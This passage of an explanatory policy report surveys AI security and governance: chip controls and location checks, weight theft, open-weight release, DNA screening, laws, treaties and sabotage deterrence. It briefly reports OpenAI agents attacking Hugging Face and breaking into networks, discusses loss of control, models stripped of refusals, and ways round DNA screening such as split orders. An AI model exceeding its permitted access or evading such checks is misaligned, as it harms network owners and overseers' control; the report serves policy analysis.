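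It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China down. Chinese companies rent a lot of computing capacity abroad, probably because they can't buy enough good chips at home, which suggests that the controls restrict them. Yet after four years of controls, their open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. If he is right, the companies either smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, and the November rule addresses only renting.

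### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its chips, but this becomes expensive when there are millions of them. CSET favours a system in which servers at known locations send each chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending the signal is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than this limit. If a chip that was supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur were in Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 37 milliseconds.

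The method is less useful near a border, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip. Inspectors can use missing replies to decide where to look, although a chip may also stop replying because it broke. CSET therefore wants to combine the signals with inspections, and have a certified third party run the system because chip companies have a conflict of interest. It expects the cost to be considerable but manageable, and warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

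In March 2026, the chip industry called location checks untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. But on 30 November it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which reports where chips are and already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers this week*. That largely settles whether tracking can work with cooperative customers, though it would be harder with smugglers.

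A stolen chip can still run after it has been located. Foster plans to propose that advanced chips need a licence to operate and check it before they connect. A smuggled chip might then be useless, but whoever issued the licences could also shut down lawful users' chips.

### Protecting weights from theft

Chip controls matter less if a state can steal a finished model and run it on chips it already has. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, sets out five security levels, one for each of five classes of thief. The table gives a simplified outline of the protective measures.

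| Level | Thieves it should usually stop | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions, such as strong passwords and prompt updates |
| 2 | A competent professional with a small budget | The normal practice of a well-run technology company |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, and strict limits on who and what can read them |
| 4 | Routine operations by the best state hackers | Hardened hardware and heavily isolated networks |
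| 5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations | Near-total isolation, with help from government security agencies |

A developer at level 3 should be safe from a terrorist group's own hackers, but a rich authoritarian state that badly wanted the weights might get past anything below level 5. Each higher level also slows down the developer's own researchers, who need the weights every day.

One of the simpler protections for model weights is to limit how fast data can leave the developer's network, since the files are so large. A compressed Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about three hours over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying it would take 16 days, giving the security team much longer to notice.

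Anthropic said it had introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. The controls were meant to stop sophisticated attackers outside government, but Anthropic did not promise that they would stop sophisticated insiders or a state operation aimed specifically at the company. This protection is closest to RAND's third level, though it falls short on insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's second level for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and up to the fourth for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's framework also requires stronger security for more capable models, but does not use RAND's scale.

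These are the companies' own goals and descriptions, and much of the outside evidence comes from security failures. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. No similar leak of a leading closed model is publicly known, but a spy agency that stole one would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

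US export law no longer does much to protect model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but BIS never enforced it, and the November rule formally repealed it. Even if enforced, the licensing requirement would have restricted only what companies chose to send and would not have stopped theft.

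### Releasing weights openly

A developer can delete a published model from its own website but not from other people's computers, so any precaution has to come before release or limit how copies spread.

Before releasing a model's weights, the developer can test it as a misuser would, by training away its refusals and measuring what it can then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Other open-weight models performed about as well on its test of practical biological knowledge, but Zhang reports that the company's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Zhang also quotes a warning from the machine-learning professor David Krueger that such tests can reveal danger but cannot prove that a model is safe. This limitation matters more for open weights, because a company that misses a danger in a hosted model can still fix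 it.

If developers leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, people who misuse the model can recover less of it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training fairly small models. The models stayed poor at the subject even after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the filtering barely affected their performance on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt. The method is also poorly suited to preventing misuse for hacking, which draws on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful. And if Anthropic is right that distillation can pass on biological ability through answers that barely mention biology, filtering by subject will miss some of the text that teaches it.

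A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, vetted defenders could use it for six months to fix the worst ones before attackers can download it. A delay is less useful against biological weapons, because a new vaccine or a stricter check on DNA orders may take years. It also achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.

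Tech Against Terrorism wants sites that host models to reject copies altered so that they no longer refuse requests, and wants governments to track how such copies spread. A ban would stop people who search a well-known site for a model that answers everything, but someone more capable can download the original and alter it the same way with free tools, or get an altered copy from another site. Some US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models altogether, but this would not remove them from the rest of the world.

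There are good reasons to release weights despite these risks. Researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on a version that nobody will change or withdraw. New companies can build products without paying a competitor for every request. Hospitals can run models on their own computers and keep patient records there. Open models also reduce the likelihood of the exclusive access that Forethought fears, because they give people an alternative to a few developers and whatever government controls them. When Hugging Face investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, it needed open-weight models because closed models refused to help.

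Supporters of openness also argue that only marginal risk should count, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with available models and information. This is the right comparison for a single release, because a model no better than ten others already online adds almost nothing, however alarming its answers look. Zhang notes, though, that researchers often struggle to agree on the baseline.

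A bigger problem is that the baseline for judging new releases keeps moving. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, each can truthfully say that its release added little, but the best freely available model ends up 20 points better. A fixed limit would avoid this, such as a rule against publishing any model that enables novices to complete a realistic laboratory trial. Zhang points out that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

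### Screening synthetic DNA

Someone who gets a dangerous design from an AI model may need custom DNA to produce it. Most laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies. A careful supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is before making the DNA. It can then fill the order, ask questions or refuse, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

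Companies that sell synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily. Scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and screening software followed a few years later, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, but it relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they did so. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

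The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main rules. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The screening companies report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

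The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised. Machines already in use are a gap, because the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

The federal screening requirement for synthetic DNA binds only people who take federal money, which is its greatest weakness. A terrorist spending their own savings can buy from a supplier that has no federally funded customers and so has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole American market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported mandatory screening in a June letter, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening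 and Recordkeeping* (2026). Supporting it was easy for the AI companies because most of the cost would fall on the DNA industry.

王 reports other objections from biosecurity specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about the 50-nucleotide limit and about customers who split an order across suppliers so that no supplier sees all of it. Drew Endy of Stanford points out that NIST has a lot to do quickly and no assured funding for it.

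AI can also make screening harder by designing sequences that do not resemble known ones. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, some AI-redesigned proteins got past screening software in computer tests. The study did not show that these proteins would be harmful, and the software companies issued fixes before publication, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. This is fairly encouraging, provided suppliers keep installing the software updates.

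How well screening would stop an attacker depends on what happens after a supplier refuses an order. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, a supplier picked at random would catch it 72% of the time. An attacker who could try five suppliers without consequences would have about an 81% chance of getting the order from at least one. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would be 28%. Reporting suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as better software. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are careless.

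Attackers can also order DNA from abroad, and China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Britain has only issued guidance on screening but is considering making it a legal duty, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

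Screening DNA orders would help most against a lone attacker or small group that needs made-to-order DNA. A state can build its own synthesisers, and someone who grows a naturally occurring microbe, as Aum Shinrikyo did with anthrax, may never order DNA. Conventional bombs, which terrorists use far more often, need other controls. Since 2021, European Union rules have barred the public from buying the most dangerous explosive ingredients without a licence and required sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supports DNA screening but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pathogen from any source.

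## Laws, agreements between states and the risk of concentrated control

The United States can punish a company for exporting advanced chips without a licence, but it has no comparable federal law for the models that run on them. American developers mostly work under voluntary agreements with the government. California, New York and the European Union have binding laws, but these cover only some of the ways terrorists or autocrats could misuse AI.

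### Voluntary measures in Washington

President Trump signed the main federal order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that this scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing.

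The order does not mention terrorism or automated AI research. It promises to protect American intellectual property from adversaries, but sets no security standard for model weights. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers. That would include a terrorist who uses AI to hack a power station, but not one who uses it to get help with a bomb. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was belatedly redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year", Newsday reported. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and how they protected their weights.

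The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, has separate agreements with the major developers to test their models before release. The tests cover hacking, biology and chemical weapons, so a model could do well on them even if it gave excellent advice on car bombs.

In September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the controls should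 stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. This measure responds to loss of control, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but would do little about a customer who misuses a model that works as intended.

A company may still find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. In June the government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that the administration already approves frontier releases in practice. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Informal pressure works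 quickly, but outsiders cannot check whether officials treat every company alike. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the confidential review framework that agencies had drawn up under the June order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Binding laws in California, New York and Europe

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and the model did one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A conventional bombing planned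 with a chatbot would generally fall outside this definition, regardless of how many people it killed.

The plan must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use of a model. Internal use could include automated AI research, which the law doesn't limit. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

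State AI laws may not last. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a federal framework that would override state laws that "stifle innovation", but Congress has not passed one.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, order the developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and names four main risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also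 lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider.

The Act has two gaps. It applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only for internal research. It also exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government could claim such a purpose for surveillance of its opponents.

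| Measure | Binding? | Terrorist use | Theft of weights | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | No | Hacking only | General policy, no standard | Not mentioned |
| CAISI agreements | No | Hacking, biology, chemical weapons | Not a stated subject | Not a stated subject |
| September accord | No | Only through general controls | Only through general controls | Only through general controls |
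| California and New York | Yes, for the largest developers | Mainly weapons of mass destruction | Developers publish their protections | Covers risks from internal use, sets no limit |
| EU AI Act and code | Act yes, code no | Mainly mass-casualty weapons and hacking | Developers must protect models | Code lists it, sets no limit |

### Conventional terrorism

Heath, who runs an AI safety company and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, found that British, American and European frameworks cover some of the weapons a terrorist might use, but that none treats terrorism as a separate risk. The United Nations counter-terrorism office has published a guide to extremist misuse of AI, but it is voluntary and places no duties on developers.

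Older terrorism laws do not close the gap. The EU requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. That rule works for a public video, but a chatbot's answer is private, and the user has already read it before an official could object. In covert tests, the GAO obtained attack plans in such private conversations.

Heath wants regular tests for terrorist misuse, permanent staff in government institutes to work on the subject, and a channel through which companies and governments share intelligence about it. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues for giving developers national-security intelligence. Sharing intelligence could help both sides, because a company may see a suspicious conversation without knowing that the police are already watching the user. But it would also give security services a new source of private conversations, so it would need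 legal limits.

In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorist use of generative AI every year, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism* (2026). Heath objects that the bill would only monitor the threat, because it would not require developers to test or fix anything. Annual assessments would still be useful, since most public evidence comes from a few interviews, court cases and company reports.

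### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three stricter laws for frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test models, with the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan bill for audits and incident reports. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan has since added disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement without the agreement of her Republican co-author. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

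The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve or limit the inputs to research, and could require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Act is the only one of the three that would directly regulate the self-improvement loop. Its emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by then.

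None of the three gives regulators much guidance on terrorism that falls short of a catastrophe. Audits also achieve little if nobody has to act on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns that companies might capture their auditors, or use costly rules to keep out competitors.

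Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

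### What rival states could agree on

No American law can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. But rival governments share some interests, and keeping dangerous AI from terrorists is probably the easiest to act on. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to controlling nuclear material. They propose that states track AI chips, protect the weights of dangerous models, and give companies reasons to stop malicious customers. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 is a precedent, having required every state since 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from groups outside government.

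The comparison with uranium works better for chips than for models, because enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, while a thousand people can copy a published model in a day. An agreement would therefore have to settle which models are too dangerous to publish. China has a reason to accept some limit, since a pandemic would reach it too, but its companies have gained many users by giving models away. Some governments also arm militant groups and might exempt those groups from the limits.

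The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel doesn't limit what either country may build, but it could help persuade Beijing that an accidental break-in to a Chinese network by an American company's agents was not an attack.

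An agreement to limit automated AI research would be much harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips can be switched from answering customers' questions to running experiments within hours. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, in a proposal they call speculative, that an AI system could examine the code inside a data centre and report only whether the project complied, so no human inspector would learn its secrets. Each country would also have to trust that the inspecting AI was not secretly loyal to the other.

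A small violation could matter a great deal. If a country declared two million H100-class chips and hid another 1%, the hidden 20,000 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at 40% of their top speed, enough to repeat DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp training run about 66 times. The hidden chips would probably not be enough to overtake a rival with a hundred times as many, so an agreement could tolerate some cheating at first, but less as algorithms improved.

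Many governments are not ready even for simpler kinds of cooperation. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose comparable safety tests, joint checks on whether developers keep their promises, and shared incident reports. But their study leaves out military AI, which rival states would most want to inspect.

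### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a way to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating between companies on how fast to proceed, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on competitors who may not agree.

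Slower progress at the leading AI companies would give defenders more time to prepare for each new capability, but it would also help other developers catch up. If the leading companies halved their pace while open-weight developers, four months behind, continued at full speed, the open-weight developers would catch up in eight months and then take the lead. They might take longer if they rely heavily on distillation, because the models they copy would improve more slowly.

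Companies that agree with competitors to hold back their products may also break competition law. The companies calling for a slower pace are already ahead, and they would benefit if everyone else had to slow down as well. A government could deal with both problems by setting the limits itself, as CAISI could under the SAFE AI Act, but it would still have to persuade other governments to do the same.

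### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect states to keep voluntary promises to pause, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger a pause. They propose that states deter each other with the threat of sabotage instead. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, or to losing control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this would keep every state from attempting such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect devastating retaliation.

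The sabotage would start quietly, with spies finding out what a project was doing. Agents or hackers could then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that was not enough, a state could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to defend. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies could still get in.

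Detecting a rival's AI project in time is harder than detecting a nuclear attack. A country can retaliate after a nuclear strike as long as some of its weapons survive, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that espionage is easy, since at most companies spies would need only one unknown flaw in employees' phones or messaging software. That may be less true of a secret military project. If spies had a 70% chance of noticing a project in time and saboteurs then had a 70% chance of stopping it, the project would still have about an even chance of succeeding. A leader who expected success to bring world domination might accept those odds.

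States would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues stress the danger of fully automated AI research most, but companies are handing research to AI gradually, so no single event shows that a limit has been passed. They want states to announce how they would respond at each stage, and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. These steps would reduce mistakes, but a leading state has little reason to accept a limit set by rivals that are behind and have reason to call almost any progress dangerous.

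Escalation is the most serious risk, since bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose placing data centres far from cities and expanding the range of cyberattacks so that states don't need to bomb them. They note that training runs are unpredictable, which makes sabotage easy to disguise. But a disguised attack is a poor warning, because engineers who blame a bug for a failed run will fix it and continue without learning that a rival objects. Even a successful attack may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

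A state could weaken the threat further by spreading its research over dozens of ordinary data centres and keeping copies of the weights in all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments should track chips, and suggest that AI inspectors could help once development needs less computing power in one place. This may happen soon. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years.

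The proposal also conflicts with protecting model weights from theft. The threat of sabotage works only if each state's projects remain open to the other's spies and saboteurs, and a spy who can corrupt a model can probably copy it too. The proposal would not prevent a takeover at home either. A president who used AI to close his own legislature might pose no immediate threat to foreign rivals, and some of them might prefer him in office. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that states will be tempted to sabotage each other, but this could lead to a series of attacks as easily as to a stable stand-off.

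### Who controls the restricted systems

Measures that keep advanced AI from terrorists usually leave it with a few companies and the governments that supervise them. For example, under the June order, officials see the strongest models first and help decide who else may use them early. Advocates had to ask the president to publish the rules governing this access.

The case for restriction is that small risks add up when many people have access to a dangerous model. If 10,000 people or groups held a model that made a catastrophic attack possible, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying one out in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a technology widely if it favours defenders, and limiting it if it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. An unnecessary restriction is also easier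 to reverse than a mistaken release, because a government cannot recall a published model.

Supporters of wide access can reply that restriction only delays terrorists, because open-weight models catch up within months, while the power it gives to insiders may last. They can also question whether those insiders should be trusted, since a president could become closely involved in the affairs of a company that his own officials regulate. If people outside government and the leading companies have capable AI, they can investigate both, and they have an alternative if either abuses its position.

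A third group would restrict the most dangerous capabilities but divide control over them. Suppose three institutions held a restricted system, and each had a 1% chance a year of being captured by someone who would abuse the system. If any one of them could use it alone, the chance of abuse within 20 years would be about 45%. If two had to agree, and captures were independent and lasted only a year, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. In practice, the institutions might be a court, a committee with members from all major parties, and an auditor paid by neither the developer nor the president. Access would be granted under published rules, and rejected applicants could appeal.

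The main weakness of shared control is that it assumes the parties sharing it are independent of each other. A president who appoints the regulator, threatens the company and ignores the courts could capture all three. The SAFE AI Act would give the power to block a release to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. International oversight would be harder for one leader to capture, but it would involve other governments, some of them authoritarian.

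Supporters of the three positions disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Restriction makes more sense where attackers gain more, so the case for it is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. They also disagree about how long a restriction would last. If a comparable open-weight model appeared four months later, insiders would have had a temporary advantage, and terrorists would get the capability anyway. A restriction that held for ten years would protect people for longer, but it would also give whoever controlled the system ten years to use it against them. Supporters of shared control therefore need courts, legislatures and auditors that could resist a leader who already has better AI than theirs.
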